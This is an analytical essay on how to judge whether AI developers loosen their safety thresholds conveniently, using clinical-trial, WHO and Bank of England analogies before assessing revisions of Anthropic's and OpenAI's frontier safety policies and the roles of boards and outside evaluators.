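In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. In 58 of the 67 trials, the reported outcomes did not match the planned ones. The trial researchers correctly reported 76% of their planned primary outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring that they were new.

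Goldacre and colleagues counted an openly declared switch in a trial as correct reporting, because researchers often have good reasons to change a plan. They also changed the plan for their own study, adding two measures at the end and explaining why. This standard is useful because outsiders can apply it without guessing at motives.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. Editors at one journal wrote that pre-specification was "not an altar at which to worship", although the letters had asked only for disclosure. Two other journals rejected every letter they received. Both said they lacked the space to report all planned outcomes, yet their trials had added an average of three or four undeclared new ones. One of the two also said that interested readers could compare the documents themselves. The comparison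 had taken the team one to seven hours per trial, and fewer than half of the trials had a public protocol from before they began.

### The World Health Organization's description of a pandemic

In early May 2009, while swine flu was spreading, the World Health Organization (WHO) removed a phrase from its website that described an influenza pandemic as causing enormous numbers of deaths. It declared a pandemic in June. WHO then thought the disease was about as severe as seasonal flu, although healthy young people seemed to suffer more, according to *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*. Critics suspected that WHO had lowered the threshold to declare a pandemic, which would trigger some governments' contracts with vaccine makers.

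WHO replied that it had changed a description, not a definition. In *The elusive definition of pandemic influenza*, Doshi quotes a WHO official admitting that the confusion "was the fault of ours". WHO had never formally defined pandemic influenza, despite preparing for it for ten years. Doshi explains that the response to swine flu followed from a separate scale of "pandemic phases", which did not take severity into account. A review committee criticised WHO in a draft report for failing to clear up the confusion, but its final report in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing.

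WHO did change a text at a suspicious moment, as its critics said, but that text did not control the decision. An outsider should first find out which wording does. The case also shows that people can be as suspicious of a change that makes a warning easier to issue as of one that makes it harder.

### The Bank of England's unemployment threshold

In August 2013, the Bank of England said it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5% until unemployment, then 7.8%, had fallen to 7%, unless inflation or financial instability became a concern. It expected that fall to take about three years. Unemployment was already down to 7.1% in figures published the following January. In February 2014 the Bank abandoned the threshold and said it would look at a wider range of evidence on how much spare capacity the economy had.

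Judged by timing alone, the Bank moved the goalposts. It abandoned its threshold about two months before the official unemployment rate fell below 7%, when higher interest rates would have been unwelcome. But it had chosen unemployment as a rough guide to spare capacity, and unemployment fell rapidly without much wage growth, which suggested that the guide was poor. The Bank had also said from the start that reaching 7% would prompt a discussion, not an automatic rate increase.

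Inflation then stayed below the Bank's 2% target for about three years, partly because oil prices fell, and the Bank did not raise rates until November 2017. The revision was probably right. People often discover that a threshold is badly chosen only when they are about to reach it.

### Six questions

An outsider looking at a changed threshold could ask:

1. Did the developer make the change before it knew the result?
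2. Does the stated reason predict this particular change, or would it justify any looser rule?
3. Do the developer's changes ever tighten?
4. Does the developer also report its current model against the old wording?
5. Who approved the change, and could they have refused?
6. What did the developer save by it?

A good reason for a change rules out other changes. The Bank argued that unemployment was a poor guide to spare capacity, which was a reason to switch to better guides, as the Bank did, but not to set a new threshold of 6%. The journals' lack of space might explain why they left out some outcomes, but not why they added others.

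After revising a threshold, a developer can still report how the model does against the old wording. This is the closest equivalent to declaring a switched outcome in a clinical trial. If the model crosses the old threshold but not the new one, readers can see the effect of the revision and decide whether they agree with it. A sincere developer loses little by doing this, provided it can still run the old tests.

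The table applies the questions to five versions of Anthropic's policy and to OpenAI's handling of Astra, the model it judged Critical in cybersecurity. "Unclear" means that the answer can't be determined from public documents.

| Change | Before the result? | Does the reason fit? | Did anything tighten? | Old wording also reported? | Who could refuse? | What did it save? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
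| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Yes for the replication threshold; no for testing intervals | Mostly | Yes, a new AI research threshold | Yes, in the latest tests before the change | Board | Possible ASL-3 safeguards; some rounds of testing |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | No; it already planned to use ASL-3 | Partly | No | Unclear | Board | Defences against more insiders |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Yes for promises about rivals; no for the entry-level researcher threshold | Yes for the promises; no for the threshold | Yes, regular risk reports | For Opus 4.6, two weeks earlier; unclear since | Board | A promise to pause whatever rivals did |
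| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Unclear | Too vague to say | Yes, a lower bar for damage | Unclear | Board | Probably little |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Unclear; models were close | Yes | Slightly, on disclosing redactions | Unclear | Board | Possibly a required review or a delay, for about four months |
| OpenAI and Astra, August to September 2026 | No change to the definition before the finding was confirmed | Too early to say | Yes, safeguards during development | Yes, the old wording was still in force | Leadership, on safeguards | Nothing; the finding was expensive |

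### The two early revisions

Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a checkpoint in October 2024, when none of its models had reached it, which counts in the company's favour. It lengthened the testing interval only after missing a deadline, but it gave a specific reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which includes a log of past changes, explains that testing every three months had left teams too little time to improve their methods. That reason would explain a longer interval but few other changes.

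Critics objected more to the new policy's vagueness, since Anthropic had replaced many specific safeguards with general standards. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* argued that the policy was too loose either to be enough if other companies adopted it or to constrain Anthropic itself. In the comments, the critic partly accepted the flexible approach, because nobody yet knew which safeguards would matter most and promising particular ones could waste effort, but said a strong version would need outside auditors.

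The change to the insider rule in May 2025 is harder to defend. Anthropic made it eight days before activating ASL-3, and nothing in that version became stricter. Anthropic argued that people were more likely to get an unguarded model by bypassing the safeguards than by theft, but a single thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. By the same argument, Anthropic could have weakened its protection against criminals outside the company, but it kept that protection.

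In Anthropic's defence, few employees could carry out such a theft. It's unclear how much the stronger protection would have cost, or whether it would have delayed Claude Opus 4.

### The 2026 revisions

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without such safeguards. Version 3.0 makes the promise depend on what rivals do, which is the change we would expect if the problem is careless rivals. Anthropic still promises to delay in some cases where it has a clear lead or where its competitors are equally careful.

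Worry about rivals doesn't explain why Anthropic also removed the entry-level researcher threshold, two weeks after saying it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached it. A rival's behaviour has no bearing on whether a model can do a junior researcher's job. Anthropic did move much of the protection elsewhere in the policy, so removing the threshold reduced its obligations less than it might seem.

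Anthropic's only stated reason for the new wording on novel weapons in version 3.3 was that it would better track the threat, which could justify almost any change. But the new wording was stricter in one respect and looser in another, and Anthropic had little to gain from it. If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic plans mainly to extend its existing protections to more kinds of use and to advise policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. It later gave Claude Opus 5.5 broader safeguards without concluding that the model had crossed the threshold. Public documents don't show whether the people who drafted the change had seen early results for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released the following month.

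Version 3.4 has the most specific reason, but its timing is among the worst. Anthropic did not want to count cases in which AI tools merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere, so adding a comparison with past progress is the change one would expect. The change also partly restored an older test, since the versions from October 2024 to February 2026 used the pace of 2018 to 2024 as their baseline.

An outsider could still disagree. In 2024, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* had raised the possibility of a slowdown, but as a problem with using the past as a baseline. If progress without AI slows down, AI has to contribute more before total progress reaches twice the old pace, so the threshold is reached later. Anthropic fixed that problem in April 2026 and reintroduced it in July. Both versions are defensible, because the April version measures how much AI contributes to research and the July version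 measures whether progress is accelerating out of control.

Anthropic also uses this threshold to decide when it must accept outside review. The policy requires a full external review if a risk report covers a model that has crossed the threshold and omits information that a reasonable safety researcher would need. Otherwise, Anthropic has to arrange an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, requests one. By making the threshold harder to reach, Anthropic therefore also postponed the point at which it would have to accept outside review without a request from the Trust. METR reviewed the relevant part of the August report anyway, and in November Anthropic said it had met the threshold.

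### Astra and the unwritten framework

OpenAI did well on the most important question, because it judged Astra by the existing definition of Critical and accepted the stricter safeguards that followed.

The planned rewrite is harder to judge. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was revising its framework as models approached or reached the Critical thresholds. Outsiders should be most suspicious of changes made at that point. OpenAI said the new text would "better reflect the capabilities of future models", which could justify either a stricter or a looser framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. If OpenAI adopts this rule, its capability thresholds will matter less, and outsiders will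 have to compare the documentation with the safeguards that the Critical thresholds used to require.

A developer can also move a threshold by reading it differently. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to attacks "of all severity levels" on "many hardened real-world critical systems". When OpenAI confirmed the finding, it summarised the definition as exploiting flaws "across many well-protected systems", without mentioning severity or critical systems. The looser summary makes the threshold sound easier to reach, so OpenAI wasn't making it easier to clear its own model. But another developer could clear a model by reading its threshold narrowly, and outsiders would have no revision to examine.

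OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion from its framework in April 2025 looks more like goalpost-moving than anything it did about Astra, though the suspicious timing doesn't prove much. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under the old rules, OpenAI would not release a model above that level (Fortune, 2025), so one more step up could have blocked a release. But the same revision abolished that rule for every category, so OpenAI could have kept persuasion in the framework and still released a more persuasive model with safeguards.

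### Do the changes ever tighten?

Of the 11 Anthropic changes compared earlier, six loosened the policy, three tightened it and two did both. If each of the nine clear changes had been equally likely to loosen or tighten the policy, at least six would have loosened it about 25% of the time. The count is therefore weak evidence of bias, and it gives a minor footnote the same weight as a major promise.

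Following a single provision through the versions is more revealing. Each major rewrite of Anthropic's policy gave the company more room to relax its own safeguards. In 2023, Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, for example if a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection and this posed a serious risk to the world. Since February 2026, it has committed to the standard it recommends for the industry only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its rivals.

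That pattern could still reflect honest learning. In 2023 Anthropic had few close competitors, and by 2026 it had several. But if competition explains the change, Anthropic should be willing to tighten the provision again if its rivals become more careful or fall behind. Its commitments to delay in those situations are a start, although Anthropic decides for itself whether the conditions apply.

In 2026, Anthropic introduced a roadmap of safety projects. It says it will try not to make the roadmap's goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". This rule against moving the goalposts does not cover the capability thresholds.

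### How a developer can fail honestly or pass dishonestly

The Bank of England would have failed the timing question despite having a good reason, and AI developers will often be in the same position because few people examine a threshold's wording closely until a model approaches it. Anthropic also releases models so often that most of its revisions will fall around the time of a close judgement. Suppose that 90% of convenient revisions come within a month of a close judgement, but so do 75% of honest ones. An observer who thought a revision equally likely to be honest or convenient should raise the probability that it was convenient only to about 55% after learning that it came within that month.

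A cynical developer could also pass most of the questions. It can forecast roughly when a model will reach a threshold, so it could rewrite the threshold six months early, before any test results exist. At the same time, it could tighten another threshold that no model is close to reaching, in a different domain. If its directors trusted management, they would probably approve both changes.

Any threshold has several flaws, some that make it too strict and others too lax. A developer that fixes only the flaws that cause it trouble can move the goalposts while giving a true and specific reason for every revision. To detect this, outsiders would have to notice which flaws it had left alone.

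Reporting against the old wording is harder to abuse, because publishing both results gives readers the facts, whatever the developer's motives. This isn't always possible, since the developer may have dropped the old tests or the tests may no longer distinguish between models. But Anthropic's last judgement about the entry-level researcher threshold rested largely on a survey of 16 employees, which it could easily repeat for each new model. Its policy requires risk reports to cover changed safeguards and missed roadmap goals, but not how current models would fare under an earlier threshold.

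### What published redlines can settle

A redline is a copy of a document that marks every addition and deletion. In late May 2026, Anthropic listed redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy, but none for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which include both major rewrites. So much of version 3.0 was new that a redline might have been nearly useless, but Anthropic could have published a table showing what had happened to each old promise.

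Outsiders can miss a policy change even when the company publishes a redline (a marked-up copy showing the edits). When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had dropped its 2023 promise to define the next safety level first. Anthropic's main version history did not mention the change, but the newsletter later added that a redline linked from the same page did discuss it. Anthropic denied that it could change its commitments at any time and pointed to its formal process for updates. It also said the policy contained thresholds for the next level, though these lacked the detailed warning tests it had originally promised.

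Outsiders can also think a policy has changed when it hasn't. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* accused Anthropic of treating its 2023 replication threshold, a success rate above 50% on certain tasks, as only a warning line. Another reader checked the documents and found that the threshold applied to a broad class of tasks, while the warning line applied to five examples. The reader thought the warning line was badly designed but that Anthropic had not clearly changed its policy. The critic apologised and corrected the claim.

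A redline also doesn't show what the developer knew when it made the change. Medical registries reduce this problem by having researchers enter the outcomes they plan to measure in a public, time-stamped record before a trial begins. Similarly, an AI developer could add to each change log entry the date it began drafting the change and the most capable model it had tested by then. Neither fact would reveal much about how the model works, and with both, an outsider could answer the timing question for versions 3.3 and 3.4.

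### Boards, reviewers and embedded evaluators

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board can therefore refuse a change, but there is no public record of whether it has ever rejected or amended one. The trust can't veto changes. Since April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and reviewers have needed its approval.

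The terms of those reviews are fairly strong. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its staff on the review can't have close personal relationships with anyone there. Between them, the reviewers see every section of the report, redacted only where the law requires it or to protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks them for public comments within 30 days. They can't disclose confidential information, such as a model's design, size or cost, but they can publish other concerns about the report or Anthropic's conduct during the review. They also judge whether the public redactions were reasonable.

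But the reviewers assess the risk report, not the policy. They can say whether a model has crossed the current threshold, as METR did in August, without being asked whether the threshold should have changed. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures. A revision that the board properly approved would pass that check even if it was convenient for Anthropic.

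Employees are better placed than outsiders to tell. Anthropic shares the full risk report with at least 200 of them. Until July, its policy promised the full report to all staff with ordinary clearance, but Anthropic said the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information justified a smaller group. It also says it will not use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns.

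Outside evaluators gained more access in late 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

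The comparison with bank examiners is generous, because examiners have legal powers and the bank can't send them home. Still, people with this kind of access could learn things that a redline doesn't show, such as whether the people who revised a threshold had already seen a new model's test results. Their work would have to cover drafts of the policy as well as tests of the models, and they would need the right to publish dates, which a company might consider confidential. They would also have to publish quickly, because within three months of revising a threshold, Anthropic may have released three or four more models under the new wording.
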